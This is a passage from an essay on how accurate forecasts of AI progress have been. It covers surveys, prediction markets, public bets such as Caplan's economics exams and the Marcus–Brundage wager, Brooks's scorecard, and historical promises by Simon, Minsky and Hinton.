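Not every group of forecasters underestimated AI. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 413 people predicted that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes the results, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* summarizes them. The combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how prominent a public issue AI would become.

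Forecasters erred in both directions on individual benchmarks. Scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster than the crowd expected. Staff of the AI Futures Project, known for predicting very rapid progress, overestimated scores on two other tests, one of software repair and one of AI research engineering. They still did well overall, and the three who let the project publish their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st.

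These forecasters had an easier task than the participants in the XPT. They were looking one year ahead instead of several, and they had already seen earlier groups' forecasts turn out too low. Two-thirds of them also made their forecasts after OpenAI announced o3, a model much better at reasoning than its predecessors.

The AI Futures Project noted that the crowd's median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, and that the crowd's accuracy on benchmarks would "naively" suggest that this date is on track. But in the same survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected them later, so accuracy over one year did not favor either view of the longer term.

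A confident dismissal on Metaculus proved correct. Users clearthis and Caracoa asked, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, whether one would do so before July 2025. The median forecast from 73 forecasters was 1%. No AI system did, so the forecast received a near-perfect Brier score of 0.0001.

Metaculus users were less accurate when they looked further ahead. In November 2024, their median date for the next solution of a Millennium problem, by people or machines, was October 2031. They gave a 40% chance that AI would solve it. Their median date for an AI to solve one independently and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal was October 2039. OpenAI's announcement came five years before the 2031 date, though the journal requirement means that the 2039 question may take longer to resolve. Metaculus forecasters were right that AI could not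 solve such a problem while their question ran, but they overestimated how long that would remain true.

### Disputes over LEAP's questions

Some of LEAP's published figures are easy to misread. For one question, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a world most like the rapid scenario.

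Readers objected that nobody had asked the panelists for that probability. The panelists had instead predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario answers "30%", and so does someone who is only 51% sure, so their confidence can't be calculated from the answer. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving them a 55% chance of winning. The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report, which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists.

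The correction matters for scoring. If 60% of the panel chooses the rapid scenario in 2030, the average expert will have underestimated its share of the vote by 37 percentage points, but it would be a mistake to say that the experts had given the outcome a 23% chance. LEAP's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence also depends on the panel's later opinion, but the institute asked for the probability that more than half the panel will agree it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100, with 2050 as the most likely midpoint if it does.

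Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in their reputation, also complained. LEAP had asked when AI would match the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. In its blog post, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

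Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post left out why the superforecasters expected an early AI win. Many questions on the test concern weather, sports or financial data, for which a program can draw on plentiful records. The human score dates from a single round in 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so comparing the two requires a statistical adjustment. New systems also take the test every two weeks, and one panelist remarked that one of them would eventually pass by chance.

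The institute's full report included these reservations, but the summary left them out, and a prediction about a particular test became enthusiasm for the machines. The opposite happened to Dreyfus and to Levy and Murnane, whose cautious statements others retold as flat denials.

### A million forecasts

All of these contests involved a few dozen AI questions at most. In October 2026, a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a much larger study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, analyzing 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents for a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 70%.

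*The knowability of the future*, which presents the research, reports that the crowds were on average very well calibrated across platforms, subjects and horizons from hours to years. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Forecasts became more accurate later mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

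Technology was among the exceptions. According to NEWSru.co.il, the crowds overestimated the chances of events in technology, military conflicts and international relations, and underestimated those of events connected with elections. The technology bias is the opposite of the one Steinhardt and the XPT found for AI benchmarks, but it matches the XPT's results on hydrogen and carbon capture.

The reported bias covers technology as a whole, so it does not show whether these crowds were also too optimistic about AI. Both findings could easily be true. Traders might overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by Friday because they don't allow for delays, yet underestimate the best exam score in three years because they don't expect rapid improvement. To find out, someone would have to separate the AI contracts from the rest and score those about releases separately from those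 about abilities.

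## Public bets and individual forecasters' records

Surveys and tournaments pool many people's answers, but a public bet ties a forecast to one person. The two sides must agree on what counts as success, set a deadline, and accept a loss if they are wrong, as Levy did with his chess bet. Some forecasters instead publish dated predictions and grade them every year.

### Turning odds into a probability

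In March 2025, Daniel Litt and Tamay Besiroglu made a bet about AI-written papers at the level of the *Annals of Mathematics*. Besiroglu staked $250 on AI succeeding, and Litt staked $750 against it. At those stakes, Litt comes out ahead on average only if AI's probability of success is below 25%, and Besiroglu only if it is higher. The bet doesn't show how far below 25% Litt's own estimate was.

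Sometimes both sides also publish their probabilities. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt staked $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus (not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus) staked $25,000 against it. The break-even probability was 5/30, or about 17%. Remmelt put the chance of a crash at roughly 25% and Marcus at about 4%, so both expected to profit. The bet defined a crash as at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia falling below stated revenues. By late 2026 all three were far above those levels, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost.

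Litt conceded in August 2026, less than 18 months into a bet meant to last almost five years. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* quotes his reasons. No AI-written paper had yet appeared in the *Annals*, but OpenAI had just published ten new results, and he expected such a paper very soon. He had assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now called "definitely not true". The models still lacked many skills that human mathematicians use, but they were so far ahead in others that they could do without the missing ones. Dreyfus and Hofstadter had made a similar mistake about chess in assuming that a machine would need to play as people do.

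### Caplan's economics exams

In January 2023 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labor economics midterm. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan anticipated the objection that amazing results would come soon and replied that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver.

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, bet against Caplan. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses, with one attempt at each, and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins $500 if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five, and loses $500 otherwise. He can appeal to another economist if he thinks an exam or its grading was unfair.

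GPT-4 retook the first exam in March 2023 and scored 73, when 60 was enough for an A. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If an AI had an even chance of an A on each exam, it would earn at least five As out of six with probability 7/64, or about 11%, so the bet had looked very good for him at even money.

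Caplan admitted that base rates had "clearly failed" him, but he did not concede, because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate was reasonable, since a model with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would still fall short of five As about 11% of the time. GPT-4's answers also varied from one attempt to the next. Barnett ran the same exam separately in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* and gave GPT-4 a score of 66. On one true-or-false question about student loans and the benefits of education, GPT-4 answered "true" for Barnett and "false" for Caplan.

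Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on his blog post, which included the exam. In April he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, as he describes in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class. Memorized answers cannot explain that result. The bet runs until 2029.

Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he accepted Barnett's offer. A post on Econlib called the record impressive but noted that some of his opponents had predicted unusual events, so he could win many of the bets just by sensibly expecting little to change. If betting on little change works 95% of the time, it should lose about one bet in 25. A reader of *AI Bet!* pointed out that someone who always predicts "no" will be right at least 95% of the time but will miss every transformative technology until it is obvious.

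Caplan showed the same skepticism about the world economy in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Under the terms in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan pays $5,000 if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. The bet is even if the chance of Karnofsky winning is one in six. Quadrupling output in 20 years would take growth of about 7% a year, roughly double the usual rate. Caplan is the judge, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan considers it merely "plausible" that output reached either level.

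### Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 the image generator DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a description but often arranged them wrongly, as it did when asked for a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right and a green table underneath. Scott Alexander bet a reader that this weakness, known as poor compositionality, would be gone within three years. The test had five descriptions, including one of a stained-glass window that showed a woman in a library and, perched on her shoulder, a raven with a key in its beak. To pass, a program had to get every detail right for at least three of the five, with ten tries at each.

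Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had met the bet's terms. The two sides had agreed to accept robots in place of people because some image generators refused to draw people. But readers objected that Imagen's pictures still contained errors. Edwin Chen, the head of the data-labeling company Surge, asked his staff to judge the pictures, and they ruled against Alexander. He withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

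Other forecasters were also too optimistic. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 forecasters put the chance that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023 at 90%. No model did, so the crowd's Brier score was 0.81. DALL-E 3 and Midjourney also fell short in January 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* found in an informal test that Google's newer model succeeded on four of the five prompts, failing only the stained glass one. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander (2025) reported that ChatGPT's 4o model had definitely succeeded, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled in his favor.

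In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet on its terms but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. The ten tries support his objection, because a program that drew a scene correctly only one time in five would have an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The test therefore could not show that a program was reliable. Still, the result counts against anyone who thought in 2022 that image generators would be unable to draw such scenes at all by 2025.

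### Underestimates by people who fear AI

People who consider AI dangerous have also underestimated what it can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers known for warning that AI could take control away from people, compared forecasts around the beginning of 2022. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

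AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Christiano's surprise was at least 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's at most 2.6, so the result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast as on Christiano's. This is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's view of the pace of progress. Christiano's forecast was clearly too low, but Yudkowsky gave only a minimum probability, so his error is harder to measure. Christiano's forecast was close to the 8.6% given by experts in the XPT and may have been well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

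Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet on rapid progress against Caplan and Litt, had earlier lost a bet on slow progress. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if at most one of a list of milestones happened by the end of 2025. The list included high scores in contest mathematics and programming, Olympiad gold, and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They conceded before the deadline and paid.

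Ajeya Cotra, who has studied the risks of AI for years, made a similar admission in March 2026 in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence. The post describes 19 software tasks that each take people more than eight hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so by February her expectations for the end of the year looked too low.

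### Marcus's bets and offers

Gary Marcus, whose examples of language models' errors led to long disputes, has also offered to bet on his views. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence did not exist by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged him to a bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single person "probably around the end of next year". In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes offering another bet, which the investor Damion Hankejh proposed to raise to $10 million.

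Musk accepted neither offer, which proves little about what he believed. People may refuse to bet for reasons other than fear of losing, according to a post on Econlib. But his forecast had a date, and *2025 in AI predictions* rates it mostly false.

Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, is more informative because it lists ten tasks. They agreed on December 30, 2024, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. A task can count even if nobody has tried it, if a panel of judges thinks AI could do it with about a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

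The judges have not ruled on any of the tasks. The last column of the table is an estimate of how they would rule in December 2026.

| Task | Situation in late 2026 | Likely ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarize it without spoilers or inventions | Models can watch video and discuss a plot, but humor is hard to test | Probably done |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Models can take in a whole novel at once | Probably done |
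| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | The prose is good enough, but facts need checking | Probably done |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Progress is fast, but "almost any" is demanding | Unclear |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | A program can check each citation against a database | Probably done |
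| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Agents write far longer programs, but not without bugs | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books | No widely accepted example | Not done |
| Write Oscar-caliber screenplays | No widely accepted example | Not done |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries | Major results in mathematics | Disputed |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | AI has written very large Lean proofs | Probably done |

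Whether AI can do the coding task depends on how "reliably" is interpreted. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will complete half of the software tasks that would take people years, provided the tasks need few new ideas and the results are easy to check. At 90% reliability, it predicts that AI will be limited to tasks that would take people hours or days.

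On the video-game task, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would play Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Playing one such game is much easier than learning almost any game in a few hours.

Marcus and Brundage also relaxed the mathematics task after Litt raised concerns. An AI now passes if it converts 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. The papers may rely only on theorems that are already in formal libraries or close to being included.

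If the judges reject the books, the screenplays and the discoveries but accept everything else, AI will have done seven tasks and Brundage will lose by one. The discoveries are his best chance of an eighth, because OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem with little human involvement. The judges would have to decide whether a mathematical proof is a scientific discovery and whether this one shifted a paradigm. As one reader commented in 2024, very few people could do the hardest tasks on the list, so Marcus could win even if AI had overtaken the average person.

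The odds are very weak evidence of Marcus's confidence. He promised $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if he lost, and Brundage promised $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice. Brundage therefore needed to believe he had at least a 91% chance of winning (20/22), while the bet was attractive to Marcus if he put Brundage's chance any lower. Both also pledged to donate their full amount whoever won, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity and some reputation. In January 2025, forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

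Marcus took a clearer position when he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in 2025. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predictions* lists his predictions for 2029, including that pure language models will still make things up, and that driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's major cities. These forecasts are much easier to score than his statements about understanding.

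### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once directed MIT's AI laboratory, published a list of dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review it every January for 32 years. He wanted to calm what he considered irrational excitement about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He gave each prediction one or more of three labels: "no earlier than" a date, "by" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050.

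By the beginning of 2020, Brooks had marked five of his predictions as entirely accurate. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), he reported that none of his predictions had been too pessimistic, apart from one he had called hot-headed, and worried that he had been too optimistic. He also rejected the pandemic as an excuse for other forecasters' missed dates, because he thinks they fail to allow for unexpected trouble.

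Brooks deserves credit for naming dates and leaving his original list unedited, but the format of his predictions makes them easier to get right. In 17 of the 18 predictions in his table on cars, he said only that something would not happen before a certain date. In the other, about cities banning human drivers from some areas, he also predicted that it would happen by a certain date. A "no earlier than" prediction is correct if the event happens after the date or never happens. For example, Brooks predicted that no public freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021. When 2021 arrived, he called himself "technically correct", but admitted that he had expected such lanes and that nobody seemed to be working on them.

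Cotra's forecasts for 2026 avoid this problem. In each of five areas, she gave AI an 80% chance of doing an easier task and a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If she is well calibrated, AI should do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Many more successes would mean she had underestimated AI, and many fewer would mean she had overestimated it.

Brooks's most important prediction about cars was that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a limited area. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024. Brooks had explained in January 2019 that "driverless" meant nobody driving the car, either from inside or remotely. Waymo's remote staff advise a car that is stuck, but the car drives itself, so the prediction was wrong by about eight years.

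Brooks had adopted a stricter test in 2021, when he declined to count Waymo's service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, because remote staff oversaw the cars. He had a good reason at the time, since Waymo would not say whether each person oversaw more than one car, and a service with one overseer per car would save no labor. But the staff were overseeing the cars, not operating them, and Brooks adopted the stricter test after the first version of the service had appeared.

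He did better on the early years of driverless cars. He expected no driverless taxi service, even a restricted one, in a major city before 2022. The Chandler service did not contradict this because Chandler is a suburb. In the same 2021 review, however, he listed GPT-3 among the "overhyped stupidities" of AI and doubted that anyone would fondly remember the field's advances of 2020. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it built from an improved version of GPT-3. His remarks were a poor guide to what happened, but they would not count in a scorecard because they have no resolution criterion.

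### Luu's review of Zitron

Ed Zitron is a technology commentator, not an AI researcher, and many of his predictions are about business. The software engineer Dan Luu reviewed them in 2026 because Zitron was the most widely cited AI skeptic he had come across. Luu's review, *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, examines one case in detail, a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow.

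| Company | Revenue, 2023 | Revenue, 2025 | Growth over two years | Growth, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 49% | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 31% | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 34% | 18% |

Luu also checked the reasoning, because a forecaster can be right by luck or wrong despite a sensible argument. Zitron had cited a drop in Facebook's users based on estimates by Similarweb, an outside tracking company, but Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. Zitron also blamed one executive for damaging Google's search engine. Luu agreed that search had serious problems but argued that Google could still have grown through YouTube and its cloud business.

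The figures are strong evidence against Zitron's account of these companies. Meta's operating profit grew only 10% in the first half of 2026 while its revenue grew 30%, which could support a complaint that AI is expensive but not a claim that the company is dying. But "dying" has no deadline, and Luu grants that someone could say Meta has not died yet.

Luu's review shows that people should not treat Zitron as an authority merely because he uses numbers. It is not evidence of how well AI researchers judge AI, because Zitron is not an AI researcher and revenue does not measure what a model can do. The review also does not compare Zitron with commentators who expected AI companies to succeed. Luu had examined futurists' predictions in 2022 and found that they were generally wrong too.

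### Which claims could fail

| Claim | Deadline | Judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2022: image generators will pass his test | June 2025 | Gwern | Came true |
| Alexander, September 2022: Imagen has already passed it | None | Surge's staff | Wrong |
| Christiano, about 2022: under 8% for Olympiad gold | End of 2025 | Either forecaster | Happened |
| Caplan, 2023: AI will not earn As on five of six exams | January 2029 | Caplan, with an appeal | Open, but very unlikely to hold |
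| Marcus, 2024: AI will do fewer than eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 | Agreed panel | Open |
| Brooks, 2018: no restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2022 | 2022 | Brooks | Held |
| Brooks, 2018: no such service with free choice of stops before 2032 | 2032 | Brooks | Refuted |
| Zitron, 2024: Meta is dying | None | Nobody | Not scorable |

Caplan, Alexander and Marcus each had an opponent with a reason to look for loopholes before agreeing to the terms. Brooks wrote and applied his own terms, so he needed nobody's agreement when he interpreted "driverless" more strictly. Caplan also judges his own bet, but he published every answer and every mark, and the grades he gave counted against his side of the bet.

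Commentators without technical training can also make testable claims. In 2026 the essayist Freddie deBoer, who doubts that AI will soon transform the economy, offered a bet with a long list of economic conditions. One is that no occupational category in US labor statistics will lose half its jobs by February 14, 2029. He wins only if every condition holds. Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gives him about a 60% chance of winning but expects many or all of the conditions to fail within six or eight years. If Kling is right, deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about where AI is heading.

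## Failed promises, dismissals that held, and the problem of selected examples

Optimists about AI have made embarrassing predictions too. The verdicts used for dismissals also apply to promises with a date. A promise is refuted if its deadline passes without the event, even if the event happens later. The length of the delay still matters, because someone who predicts that a task will take ten years when it takes forty has misjudged the pace of progress, while someone who promises something that never happens may have misjudged what machines can do.

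### The early promises

Herbert Simon's 1957 forecast of a computer chess champion was one of four. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that he made them at a meeting of operations researchers and published them the next year with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the talk. Simon also expected that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics would credit with "considerable aesthetic value". The fourth forecast was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He had some evidence for the music forecast, since a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing and a judge he trusted had called the result interesting.

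None of the four forecasts had come true by 1967. A computer took 40 years to become chess champion, four times as long as Simon predicted. Piet Hut predicted that Go would take a hundred years, about five times as long as the 19 it took. The length of the delay for the theorem depends on what counts as discovering one. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, but a person had posed it, as people had posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026. Critics still disagree about machine music, and most theories in psychology are not computer programs.

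Simon's other famous promise is that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. He wrote it in 1960, so the deadline was 1980, though people often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep jobs in face-to-face services, work on rough terrain and some kinds of problem solving. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, traces Simon's whole analysis to the economic principle of comparative advantage, under which people specialize in whatever they do least badly relative to machines.

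In context, Simon's view of employment is more moderate, because comparative advantage would leave people some work even if machines could do everything better. But he introduced the sentence about machines with the word "technologically", so his forecast of their capabilities was as sweeping as it sounds, and it was wrong.

Marvin Minsky, co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". A generation is 25 or 30 years, so the prediction had failed by 1997. It describes 2026 much better, which makes Minsky roughly 30 years early.

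An even bolder promise attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky immediately denied saying this and later called the quotation made up. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a Stanford robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. One of the robot's builders said Darrach had described demonstrations that never took place. The prediction has a clear deadline, but it is not fair to count it against Minsky.

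In 1962 the statistician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far more intelligent than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his new date was 16 years later than the one he had given eight years before.

These men were more optimistic than most of their field. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly three-quarters therefore rejected timetables like Simon's and Good's, and the 42% who expected it to take more than 50 years were right.

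### Radiologists and the company forecasts of 2025

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told an audience in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added that it might take ten, but people who repeat the remark often leave that out.

Hinton's five-year forecast failed, because in 2021 the available programs mostly looked for one or a few conditions each, while a radiologist has to notice whatever is on the scan. The ten-year forecast ran out in November 2026, and whether it held depends on what "do better" covers. Programs match or beat specialists at some well-defined tasks, such as finding signs of cancer on mammograms, but radiologists also choose which scans to do, carry out procedures and advise other doctors. In 2025 Hinton said he had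 spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. His advice to stop training radiologists was worse than his forecast. American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025 and still could not fill all their vacancies.

Company leaders made several forecasts with deadlines in 2025. In March, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code. By September this was true of some teams at Anthropic but not of programmers in general, and his forecast had been about jobs across the economy. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. The forecast was wrong, but it seems to have been off by a year or two rather than decades.

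Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. Nobody can score this forecast, because "may" allows for either outcome. In June he wrote that systems able to reach novel insights would likely arrive in 2026. That came true in May 2026 at the latest, when an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That deadline is still a few months away. The mathematical results support the forecast in only one of the many fields it covers.

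| Promise | Deadline | Verdict | Done since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be chess champion | 1967 | Refuted | 1997 |
| Simon, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important theorem | 1967 | Refuted | 1996 or 2026, depending on "discover" |
| Simon, 1957: most psychological theories will be programs | 1967 | Refuted | No |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any human work | 1980 | Refuted | No |
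| Minsky, 1967: few parts of intellect will remain out of reach | About 1997 | Refuted | Largely, by 2026 |
| Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence in three to eight years | 1978 | Not scorable, because he denied saying it | – |
| Hinton, 2016: neural networks will outdo radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Refuted for 2021 | For some tasks |
| Amodei, 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | Refuted | At leading AI companies |
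| Altman, 2025: AI will likely reach novel insights | End of 2026 | Came true | – |
| Anthropic, 2025: AI will match Nobel winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Open | – |

### Ninety-five predicted dates

Researchers have also tried to collect predictions systematically. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 statements about AI, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the stated year if someone gave it a 50% chance.

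Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common, so many of the experts must be far off, whatever the right date turns out to be. About a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, which is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to be exciting but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 chose a date within five years of their expected death.

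Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts gave the same answers, came from a spreadsheet mistake that Katja Grace later traced. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column they took for "expert" recorded how a person had arrived at the date. "Expert authority" meant roughly that the person had relied on an expert's intuition, either their own or someone else's. Five people, including Good and Rodney Brooks, were in both the expert and non-expert groups.

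AI Impacts then sorted the predictors by what they worked on, and Armstrong calculated how far away each group's predicted dates were. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically toward general intelligence.

| Group | Human-level AI 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

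Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The groups are small, but they clearly differ. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* proposes that people who already think AI is near are more likely to enter the field, especially AGI research. Because they also make most of the public predictions, the published dates could be decades too early even if everyone is sincere. AI Impacts concedes that the AGI researchers might just have known more. After the progress of the last few years, 2033 no longer looks far-fetched.

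In the original study, Armstrong and Sotala also found that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the whole collection, and inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that failed predictions are not a fair sample of old ones. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed, and half of those six are ten-year predictions, though only a third of all the predictions were. Short predictions fail first, so they will be overrepresented among failures even if people's habits never change.

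AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how removing duplicates, survey averages and statements that were not about general AI left 65 predictions. Muehlhauser found that 46 of these came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews. People who volunteer a date tend to be those with a surprising one, and when AI Impacts compared the statements with surveys of similar people, the survey dates tended to be about a decade later. All six public predictions from before 1980 put general AI less than 30 years away, while the median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years.

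### Grading the futurists

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong and colleagues split them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade as many as they could, in random order. Of 531 grades, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", for a total of 42%. Kurzweil's own review had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions with 34 volunteers. About 24% of their grades were "true" or "weakly true", and half were "false".

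Dan Luu, who later checked Ed Zitron's record, was much stricter in his 2022 review of futurists. He graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia exactly as written and judged 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Much of the gap between 7% and 86% comes from how near misses were graded, and some from which list was used. The Wikipedia list omitted one of Kurzweil's best forecasts, his 1990 prediction that a computer would beat the top chess player by 2000.

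Luu took his futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones rather than choosing them for their mistakes. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his book that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Luu blamed a shallow grasp of the subject, a habit of extending every exponential trend, and a failure to learn from earlier misses. For contrast, he added some people he remembered as accurate, such as the software engineer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. He admitted that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. Because he selected only this second group for accuracy, the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to method.

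Most of these forecasts were about phones, space colonies or human lifespan, so they are weak evidence about AI. But they do show that bold promises about technology tend to do badly when someone grades all of them.

### Dismissals that held

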